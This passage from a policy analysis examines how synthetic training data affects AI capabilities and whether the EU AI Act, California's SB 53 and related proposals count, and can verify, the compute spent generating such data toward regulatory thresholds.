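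| Niklaus and colleagues | 7.8 × 10^20 | 3.4 points above the best web text, for a smaller student | Measured in chip-hours |
| *It's All Training* | 5.6 × 10^20 | 11 to 17 points above web-trained students | Measured: up to seven times the student's training, in chip-hours |

Phi-4 is the only large model in the table, but Microsoft changed its post-training as well as its data, so its results don't come from a controlled comparison. The largest controlled run, DatologyAI's, used less than a thousandth of 10^25 FLOP.

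Some evidence suggests that the gains last as models grow. DatologyAI's advantage over RedPajama was 6.7 points for its smallest model, 7.3 for the middle one and 7.1 for the largest. Larger developers may also need synthetic text more. Yu and Xiong expect fresh text to cover only about a tenth of what the next generation of frontier models could use, and when fresh text is that scarce, rewriting existing text works much better than repeating it.

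A developer training at 10^25 FLOP has probably already filtered its web pages and added synthetic text, so the 2.7-fold saving over Nvidia's data is a better guide to what it could save than the 7.7-fold saving over RedPajama. Even 2.7 may be too high if the developer's data is better than Nvidia's.

In DatologyAI's runs, the benefit of text in a single style, such as question-and-answer pairs, levelled off as training went on, while a varied mixture kept helping. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might use 15 trillion tokens, over 80 times as many as DatologyAI's largest model, so it would need far more variety in its data.

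Part of the gain may come from matching the format of the tests. In the Hugging Face experiments, models trained on text rewritten as tables with questions scored 18.7 points higher on SQuAD, a reading test, but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (7.66 instead of 9.25). Large models learn question formats in post-training anyway, so they would gain less from seeing them earlier. To check for this effect, Yu and Xiong fine-tuned their students on ordinary instruction data. The advantage over repetition shrank only from 4.1 to 3.7 points, which suggests that most of the advantage did not come from format.

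### Facts and variety

Synthetic text is a poor source of facts that the model that generated it lacks. Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. It did better than phi-3, the previous model in the series, at mathematics and programming but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages replaced half of the synthetic text, the gap fell to 7.7 points. This is one reason Microsoft kept ordinary web pages in phi-4's training data.

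The PleIAs students show the same limit more directly. Their mixture-of-experts model declined to answer 20 per cent of the time when asked about subjects in its Wikipedia articles, and 67 per cent of the time when asked about other subjects. The share of its checkable claims that were correct also fell, from 82 to 62 per cent. A web-trained model with about as many active parameters declined 7 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent of its claims were correct. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but the student still lacked the knowledge.

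Rewriting can introduce errors too. Before Yu and Xiong trained their rewriter, only 35 per cent of the exercises it made had a relevant question and a correct answer that the source supported. Training for faithfulness raised the share to 96 per cent. A developer that skips this step may end up with a large dataset that is mostly wrong.

Synthetic text loses variety because models repeat the same patterns. Hugging Face researchers asked several small models to turn web pages into mathematics problems and examined 10,000 results from each. Of Qwen 3's results, 7,619 began in exactly the same way. SmolLM2's problems were sloppier, and in a smaller sample only 68 per cent came with a complete solution, but its text was more varied and models trained on it performed better. In all four formats the researchers designed, models trained on a mixture of synthetic and ordinary web text performed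 better than models trained on synthetic text alone.

### Training on model output repeatedly

Training each model on the previous one's output can degrade the models as well as reduce variety. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) observed this degradation, called model collapse, in a series of models trained this way. Each model produces rare material slightly less often than it occurs in its training text, so the next model is trained on less of it, and after several rounds the material disappears.

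Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the collapse depends on discarding the original text. When they kept the human text and added each model's output to it, the damage stayed limited. Yu and Xiong saw a related effect in a three-round experiment, where their student lost more than a quarter of its gain over repetition when they discarded the synthetic text from earlier rounds. Their rewritten text was still somewhat more uniform than the original, so keeping old data reduces the problem without removing it.

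Model collapse is a weak barrier to using synthetic data in one model, because developers have no reason to delete good human-written text. It would matter more to a company that relied on a long chain of models, each generating most of the training data for the next.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

A developer that wants to use a strong teacher must either get access to one or train it. Training one may cross the threshold that the student avoids. For example, a training run the size of GPT-4's would cross the EU's threshold.

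But a teacher doesn't have to come from the same company or be very large. According to *It's All Training*, AI companies already add reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 to their pre-training data. R1's weights are public, and its training compute was below both the European and the American thresholds. A model with 1 or 2 billion parameters is often enough for rewriting text.

The other supposed limit is that a student model that imitates its teacher should end up no better than the teacher. DistilBERT was no better than its teacher, and Abdin and colleagues say that the earlier phi models largely distilled GPT-4's abilities. Phi-4 went further because Microsoft did more than copy GPT-4o's answers. For questions without a reliable solution, the researchers generated several answers and used the most common one. They discarded questions on which every answer agreed, because those were too easy,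 and questions on which the answers were entirely inconsistent. They checked programming answers by running the code. Phi-4 therefore learned from answers that were better on average than a single attempt by GPT-4o.

In post-training phi-4, Microsoft's researchers searched for individual tokens that strongly affected whether a solution succeeded. To find them, a model completes a partly written solution many times, and the researchers count how often it reaches the right answer before and after each token. One published illustration used 529 completions per token. The researchers then trained phi-4 on about 250,000 pairs of tokens to prefer the helpful token in each pair to the harmful one. Nearly all the compute in this method goes into sampling. Generating a hundred completions takes about 33 times as much compute as training once on a text as long as one of them.

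In science and mathematics, where this checking was possible, phi-4 outperformed GPT-4o. It scored far lower than GPT-4o on SimpleQA's factual questions, since a small model cannot work out a date or a name that it never learned. The ceiling therefore seems to hold for knowledge but not for tasks where a developer can tell good answers from bad ones.

Rewriting avoids the ceiling in a different way, because the knowledge comes from the source text. Yu and Xiong replaced their rewriter with one built from the 400-million-parameter student after it had been trained by plain repetition. The new text was worth 4.8 times as much as repetition, almost as good as the 5.2 they got with the stronger rewriter. Other companies' models still helped grade the text, so the process was not fully self-contained.

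AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case of learning without a stronger teacher. Google DeepMind gave it the rules of Go but no human games, and spent most of its compute on searching before each move. The search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and training the network on those moves made later searches stronger. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier Go program, including those that had learned from human experts.

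Most tasks that language models do have no check as dependable as the rules of Go, but developers are trying to widen the range of answers that a computer can check. OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold-medal-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Epoch AI. If such checkers become reliable for open-ended work, the AlphaGo Zero pattern could extend to many more of the tasks that general-purpose models do.

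Gains in one subject do not automatically carry over to others. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning on synthetic data, with about 2 per cent more compute. They add that such small models seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones on tasks that need reasoning across subjects.

### How large the shift could be

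For a general-purpose model near 10^25 FLOP, better data could plausibly have the same effect as two to three times as much training compute. This is an estimate, because the largest controlled comparisons used about a thousandth of that compute. It relies mainly on the 2.7-fold saving over Nvidia's data and the roughly threefold gain in *Rephrasing the Web*, and it assumes that neither shrinks much at larger scale. A developer that already uses good synthetic data already has part of this gain.

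At the upper end, a threefold gain, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one that would otherwise have needed 2.7 × 10^25. A developer could therefore keep a model that lawmakers meant to cover below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Matching a 10^26 FLOP model while staying below that threshold would take more than a tenfold gain. Phi-4's results suggest that gains of that size are possible on science and mathematics tests, but not in general. At Epoch AI's lower rate, ordinary algorithmic progress also delivers about a threefold gain each year, and the two gains overlap because better data is part of that progress.

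The uncounted compute can be much smaller than the gain it produces. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model rewrites 5 trillion tokens for a student whose own training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Reading the originals and writing the new versions would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the training compute. The student's total would stay under 10^25 FLOP even if a law counted all of it.

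With a large teacher, the best available guide to data compute is the estimate for phi-4, 25 per cent of training compute. Adding that much to the total would change the legal status only of models whose training runs fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, or between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 under the American laws. Heavy sampling and checking could push data compute to several times the training compute, as it did for SYNTH. But SYNTH's student was tiny and took little compute to train, so its ratio is weak evidence about a model ten thousand times larger.

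## Whether the rules can count and check compute spent on data

A developer that generates text with a large teacher model and keeps only the best can use more compute on the data than on the training run. EU lawmakers counted that compute toward their legal threshold, while American lawmakers did not mention it. Finding it is also harder for a regulator than checking the size of a training run.

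### What the laws count

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to a model's "cumulative" training compute. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, this total includes activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Recitals help courts interpret the act but create no duties by themselves.

The European Commission gave the details in its guidelines of July 2025. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that the public cannot access, they should count the forward passes that produced it, including those for text they discarded. They may leave out the compute for:

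- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the teacher model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models
- tests that do not improve the model, such as safety evaluations
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer throws away

Rejected candidates therefore seem to count if the developer trained on others from the same batch, but not if the whole attempt failed.

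The Commission uses this broad total only for the 10^25 threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which indicates that a model is general-purpose, providers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Small models can have the most data compute relative to training compute, but leaving it out does little harm because the duties above the lower threshold are light.

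Providers only have to estimate compute to within 30 per cent, in their own best judgement. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But officials will base their enforcement on the guidelines, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not list which compute counted toward its threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether even fine-tuning counted, and nothing in the order covered the compute used to generate data.

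California's definition is more detailed but does not mention data. The total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer could argue that generating text beforehand is neither the training run nor a modification of an existing model. The state could reply that "shall include" introduces a list that need not be complete, and that a model trained on generated text "was trained using" the compute that generated it. The developer probably has the stronger argument, because the legislators named several stages of training but left out generating data, which EU lawmakers had named a year earlier.

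On that reading, whether the same work counts can depend on when the developer does it. When a model generates thousands of attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning, the compute for those attempts is naturally part of "computing for" reinforcement learning. If an earlier model generates the attempts and the developer saves the good ones for pre-training, the compute probably does not count.

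### A narrower count

Erben and colleagues, who studied the question for the Commission's research centre, recommended a narrower count than the one the Commission adopted. By default, they would count all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model. In doubtful cases, they would count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

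Under the second question, compute spent on self-play like AlphaGo Zero's counts, but compute spent generating ordinary synthetic text does not, because a developer could train any model on that text. Erben and colleagues also exclude data preprocessing, the training of models that generate data, and failed experiments.

Erben and colleagues have practical reasons for excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. An auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. Two companies that train on the same text should also get the same compute total, whether they generated the text or bought it. They regard better data as a form of algorithmic progress, which regulators should handle by adjusting the threshold. They acknowledge that Recital 111 supports counting the compute used to generate synthetic data.

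Experiments on data quality give their position some support, because filtering that used little compute often helped as much as generation that used a lot. A regulator that counted every FLOP used on data would therefore still miss much of the improvement from better data. But adjusting the threshold would affect every developer, including those that used no compute on synthetic data.

To limit paperwork, one proposal would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. If a regulator applied that allowance to compute spent on data, phi-4 would be right at the limit, because Epoch AI estimates that its data took a quarter as much compute as pre-training, or a fifth of the two combined.

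The table compares the three counts. "Probably" marks an inference from the general wording where the text does not address the case.

| Compute used for | EU, 10^25 threshold | California | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Sampling answers during reinforcement learning | Counts | Probably counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded text | Probably not | Does not count if reusable |
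| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Probably not | Does not count if reusable |
| Filtering text that people wrote | Probably counts | Probably not | Does not count |
| Running a teacher to get its probabilities | Probably counts | Unclear | Counts |
| Training the teacher | Does not count | Probably not | Does not count |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | Unclear | Does not count |

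Erben and colleagues count the compute for running a teacher in distillation, which fits poorly with their own test. A teacher's probabilities for a fixed text are the same whichever student learns from them, so a developer could store and reuse them much like synthetic text.

### Cases that strain the rules

The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. That reason applies better to a company that downloads web pages, some of which a model wrote, than to one that generated the data itself, knows how much compute that took and then published it. In the earlier example of a developer that kept one candidate in ten, publishing the data could remove 4 × 10^25 FLOP from the total and leave 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, though the guidelines do not settle whether the discarded text, which nobody would publish, still counts.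 Publishing would give the data to competitors, so few companies are likely to do it only to stay under the threshold.

In the EU, the compute used to generate private data should count even when a developer buys the data, since the Commission makes no exception for data that someone else generated. But the buyer often cannot work out how much compute that was. It would have to submit little more than a guess, documenting its assumptions and uncertainties as the Commission asks. A rule requiring sellers to disclose the compute would help, at least with sellers that EU law can reach.

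The EU doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total, even when the same developer owns both. If it did, any student of a teacher trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would cross the threshold, however small the student. But the exclusion leaves a loophole, because a developer can train a large teacher and release only the student.

Another part of the guidelines might narrow this gap. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product to others. A regulator could argue that generating a product's training data is such a process, so the teacher's developer would have duties for the teacher as well. The Commission does not give that example, and a company would surely dispute it.

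The guidelines have no rule for dividing the compute spent on a dataset among the models that share it. Read literally, they require all of it to be counted toward each model. That counts the same compute several times, but the threshold is a guide to each model's abilities, and each model learned from the whole dataset.

The Commission's general rule seems to include filtering data, which matters mainly when the developer uses a large model to judge the data. Erben and colleagues would count data selection only when it depends on the model being trained, as in active learning, where the developer chooses the next examples based on the model's current performance.

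The Commission treats reward models like teacher models, excluding the compute used to train them but not the compute used to run them. During reinforcement learning, their scores are used directly in the parameter updates. In California, both training and running a reward model might count as computing for reinforcement learning.

A company may also use synthetic data to improve a model that someone else trained. In the EU, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, the company becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties limited to the modification. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The limit can therefore be much lower for a model whose developer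 does not disclose its training compute than for Llama. When the original provider improves its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the model's total.

California has no such fraction. A company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a small firm that fine-tunes a frontier model does not qualify.

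### Adjusting for the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust for the compute that developers save by reusing models, instead of adding up all the compute behind a model. For models that learned from other models, they would lower the usual threshold tenfold, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

The regulator would only have to know that a developer used a teacher model, not how many tokens the teacher model generated or how many the developer rejected. But so many developers now train on synthetic text that extending the adjustment to it could apply the lower threshold to most new models. A tenfold adjustment also looks too large for general-purpose models, because better data seems to improve them about as much as perhaps two to three times the training compute would. A regulator could choose a smaller factor but would have little evidence from large models to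 base it on.

Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 per cent cutoff for fine-tuning resembles a provision of the vetoed bill SB 1047. Under that provision, a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have counted as a new covered model.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on standard tests as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording would have covered a model improved through better data, with no need to count the compute spent on the data. It would also have made a developer's duties depend on a forecast of test scores. Legislators dropped it from the final bill.

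### What regulators can ask for

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model's training compute will cross 10^25 FLOP. The Commission wants an estimate of that compute to two significant figures, with a description of how the provider made it, and expects providers to prepare the estimate before the main pre-training run. By then a provider has normally generated much of its pre-training data, so it can measure the compute used for that instead of predicting it.

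A provider below the threshold sends no notification, but the AI Office can request its technical documentation, which must include the compute and time used for training and the known or estimated energy consumption. The act exempts providers of free, open-source models from this documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk. If officials suspected that compute spent on data took an open model over the threshold, the provider might have no documentation to give them.

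The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. By Mondaq's account, neither group was about compute totals.

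California's regulators get less information, because SB 53 does not require transparency reports to state a model's training compute. The quarterly breakdown of computing power that state agencies proposed in November would help only if it listed data generation separately.

### Finding data compute in the records

Erben and colleagues want providers to report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate of training compute. Across 23 models that Epoch AI examined, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A gap of more than tenfold would be evidence that the provider had broken the rules.

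The parameter estimate covers only the training run, so in the earlier example it stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP however the developer gets the text. Compute spent on data can appear only in the hardware records, and only if they include the machines that generated the data. Those machines may be separate from the training cluster, and the developer may have used them months earlier.

If the records are complete and the developer kept everything the teacher wrote, the hardware estimate is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.4 times the parameter estimate. That gap is within the usual disagreement between the two methods, even though the data compute has taken the model over the EU's threshold. If the developer instead kept one candidate in ten, the gap is more than fivefold. That should prompt questions, but it is below the tenfold gap that Erben and colleagues treat as evidence of a violation.

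They would set the official total at the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). That is reasonable when both are imprecise measurements of the same thing, but it would not work for a regulator that counts data compute, because one of the estimates leaves it out. A model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training and 8 × 10^24 of data generation has a true total of 1.4 × 10^25, but the geometric mean of 6 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 is 9.2 × 10^24, which is under the threshold.

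An assessor could also miscount FLOP from hardware records. If chips generate text at the 3 per cent of peak speed implied by Hugging Face's figures, assuming the 40 per cent typical of training would overstate the FLOP about 13-fold.

Those records cannot separate one technique's compute from another's, so Erben and colleagues advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques. Their own exclusion of reusable synthetic data works only if developers generate that data on separate machines or at separate times. The Commission's rule has the same difficulty because it counts private but not public synthetic data.

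A better check would treat data generation as a separate computation. The developer would record which model wrote the text, how many of its parameters were active, and how many tokens it read and wrote, including rejected ones. An inspector could work out the FLOP from those numbers and compare the total with the hours in the hardware records. This would work for data the developer generated itself. If it bought the text from another company's model, its invoices might list the number of tokens, but its hardware records would not include the computation.

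### Clues from outside the company

Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how those chips were connected. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could recognise a large training run by its use of tens of thousands of chips on a fast network. Generating training text doesn't need such a network, because many small groups of chips can each work on different documents. To a cloud company, this may look the same as a chatbot answering customers. The total compute a customer rented still gives an upper limit on how much of it went to generating text, but that total includes everything else the customer did with the chips.

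The AI Office would also have trouble getting the records. About three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues found that the act does not clearly empower the office to demand cloud records. They suggest that providers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. Such records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

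Employees may be the best source of information about data compute, since the engineers who built a dataset know which model wrote it and how much of the output they discarded. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has violated the law, and requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But SB 53's protections apply to employees of frontier developers, so an employee who reported that uncounted data compute had taken a model over 10^26 might first have to show that this compute counts toward the threshold.

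A regulator can also look for models that are too capable for their declared compute. Erben and colleagues would treat unusually good test results as a reason to investigate. This method is too imprecise to detect most uses of synthetic data. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is about as much as better data might add. A model can also stand out because its developer found a more efficient architecture, as DeepSeek did. Unusually good results can therefore justify a request for records but cannot prove that the declared total is wrong.

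None of these checks would reliably catch a developer that deliberately hid training runs or split them to stay below a threshold.

### Designs that comply on paper

Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to build models that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. Their own definition favours reusable synthetic data over methods tied to one model's training, and California's probably does too. The Commission's definition encourages developers to publish their data, or to use more compute to train a teacher model and less to run it.

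The Commission has some protection against this because it starts from a general rule and says its list of exclusions may change. A fixed list would be easier to exploit, but it would give more certainty to developers, who may plan models years ahead and could otherwise find that a technique they had left out of their compute count now has to be included.

Gaps in the compute count would matter far more under a cap like MIRI's than under the current disclosure laws, because crossing the threshold has different consequences under each.

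### California's review

The California Department of Technology accepted public comments on SB 53's definitions until 1 June 2026 and is due to finish its first review of them by 1 January 2027. The State of California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, does not yet list a finished report.

The department must consider criteria that conflict on whether to count compute spent on data. It must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and matching the EU's total would mean counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. But it must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and verifiable by outsiders, and a definition that includes this compute is neither, especially when a developer buys its data.

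SB 53's definition already includes reinforcement learning, and the department could recommend also including data generation or explicitly excluding it. Either change would remove the doubt about whether "shall include" covers data generation. If the department recommends counting data compute, the legislature would also need to require developers to record it, because the state has no figures to check.
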